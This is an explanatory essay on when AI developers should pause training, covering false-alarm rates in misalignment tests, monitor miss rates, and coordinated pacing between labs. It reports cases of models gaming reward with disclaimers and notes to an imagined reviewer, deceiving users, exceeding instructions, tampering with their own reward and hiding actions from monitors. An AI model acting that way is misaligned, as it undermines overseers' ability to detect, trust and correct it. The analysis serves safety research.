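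The plan requires only that some test detects serious misalignment before the model can do irreparable harm, so nobody has to understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when a model in reinforcement learning began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers that earned it reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to begin new reinforcement learning from the same base model.

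Repeated false alarms would make this plan slower and also less safe. Let m be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, e the chance that a misaligned model passes every test, and f the chance that an aligned model fails at least one. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, and the attempts are independent, the odds that the final model is misaligned are

m/(1 − m) × e/(1 − f).

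The average number of attempts is

1/(me + (1 − m)(1 − f)).

Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and that the developer retrains until a model passes every test. If a single test misses 40% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 10% of aligned ones, the final model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. With six such tests that err independently, only 0.4% of misaligned models pass them all, but 47% of aligned models fail at least one. The average number of attempts rises from 1.25 to 2.3, but the chance that the final model is misaligned drops to about 0.2%, which is a strong argument for having many tests.

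Now suppose that each of the six tests wrongly fails 30% of aligned models and is no better at catching misaligned ones. An aligned model fails at least one test 88% of the time, so the developer needs more than ten attempts on average. The chance that the final model is misaligned also rises to about 0.9%, because the tests reject more aligned models while still passing the few misaligned ones that can evade them.

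The formula leaves out what developers do after each alarm. They may find and remove the cause of a correct alarm, but a false alarm has no such cause, and a change that stops it may only have made the model better at passing the test. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges this selection pressure. It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, even a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. If the pressure raised e from 0.4% to 10% in the example with six tests and f at 47%, the final model would have a 4.5% chance of being misaligned.

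A persistent false alarm could also lead to the wrong conclusion about alignment. Under the plan, developers change course if attempts keep failing in the same way, and a faulty test would produce that pattern. A developer should therefore pause before going back, and repeat the test on the same checkpoint with new examples and a different method. The developer should also reserve one good test for the final model.

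### The case for pausing readily

A developer can resume a paused run, but some of the harm that a dangerous model might cause would be permanent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this difference some weight. Its criteria for singling out abilities include whether the potential harm is severe and whether it is "instantaneous or irremediable". At the highest level of ability, called Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. If harm could occur faster than people can respond, a developer who waits for clear proof of danger will pause too late.

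Uncertainty about the monitors strengthens this argument. If a monitor detects a share d of all breaches, it misses an average of (1 − d)/d breaches for each one it detects. That is one missed breach for every nine detected if d is 90%, and one for each it detects if d is 50%. A developer that doesn't know d can't assume that the breach it found was the only one, which is a good reason to pause related runs as well.

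OpenAI's earlier monitoring seems to have missed a good deal. The company began reviewing past activity after the July incident, and the review has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. One of the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

Continuing to train can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model was willing to attack other systems and tamper with its own reward, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training and more than several public Claude models. Anthropic picked the environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows the effect of concentrated exposure to such environments. It still supports pausing to repair environments once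 a monitor has found that a model is learning to cheat in them.

### The case for reluctance

The best argument against a pause is that other safeguards may make it unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic held that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. A developer that can isolate a risky environment, or block a single action before it takes effect, may get most of the protection of a pause while the rest of the run continues.

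Competition makes a needless pause more harmful. If a careful developer stops and others don't, the most capable models may come from companies with weaker safeguards. A developer's lead over competitors limits how long it can pause without falling behind. With a three-month lead, it can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but two false alarms of that length would leave almost no time to pause for a real emergency. OpenAI has complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

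This reasoning has already changed Anthropic's commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers' policies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained such a pledge (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed it, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had always reserved the right to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although many people had read the policy as a promise to pause even if competitors did not. Supporters of the change inside Anthropic also thought some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

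The new version relies more on openness. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments", and a report on risks every three to six months. Critics can hold the company to these only by embarrassing it. But a binding pledge gives a company a strong reason to decide that its model has not quite reached the threshold, and outsiders may struggle to prove otherwise.

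Similar pressure affects the people who respond to alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At the time, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. It is now making alarms harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise. It needs both changes, because if most alarms are false, a stricter rule on dismissals will mainly add delays, and staff will look for ways around it.

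The case for pausing a whole run is strongest when the pause is short and follows a confirmed breach, because the developer then knows that a safeguard has failed and what to repair. It is weakest when the pause is open-ended and rests on a weak signal. The OpenAI pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, a modest delay for closing real gaps in safeguards. An automatic trigger with a high false-alarm rate would be much harder to justify for a whole run. It would be better used to stop single jobs, with staff pausing the run only if they confirm the breach or can't rule it out.

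### Pausing together

Developers would lose less by pausing if their competitors paused too. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the commentator thezvi proposed an informal version of a coordinated pause, in which Anthropic, then in the lead, would hold back its largest new models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic has called for a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism for coordinated pacing, which would have to involve governments.

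InfoCom reports that OpenAI made its own proposal in December 2026, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed level of ability. This trigger would act before any incident occurred, and a model could not avoid it by hiding its behaviour from a monitor. It would also delay some models that would have done no harm, but no developer would lose its lead if the delay applied to all of them.

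A model's ability is hard to measure in a way that everyone accepts. OpenAI favours perplexity, supplemented by other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without setting off the trigger. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because these come from the company's internal code. OpenAI has not said who would enforce the limits.
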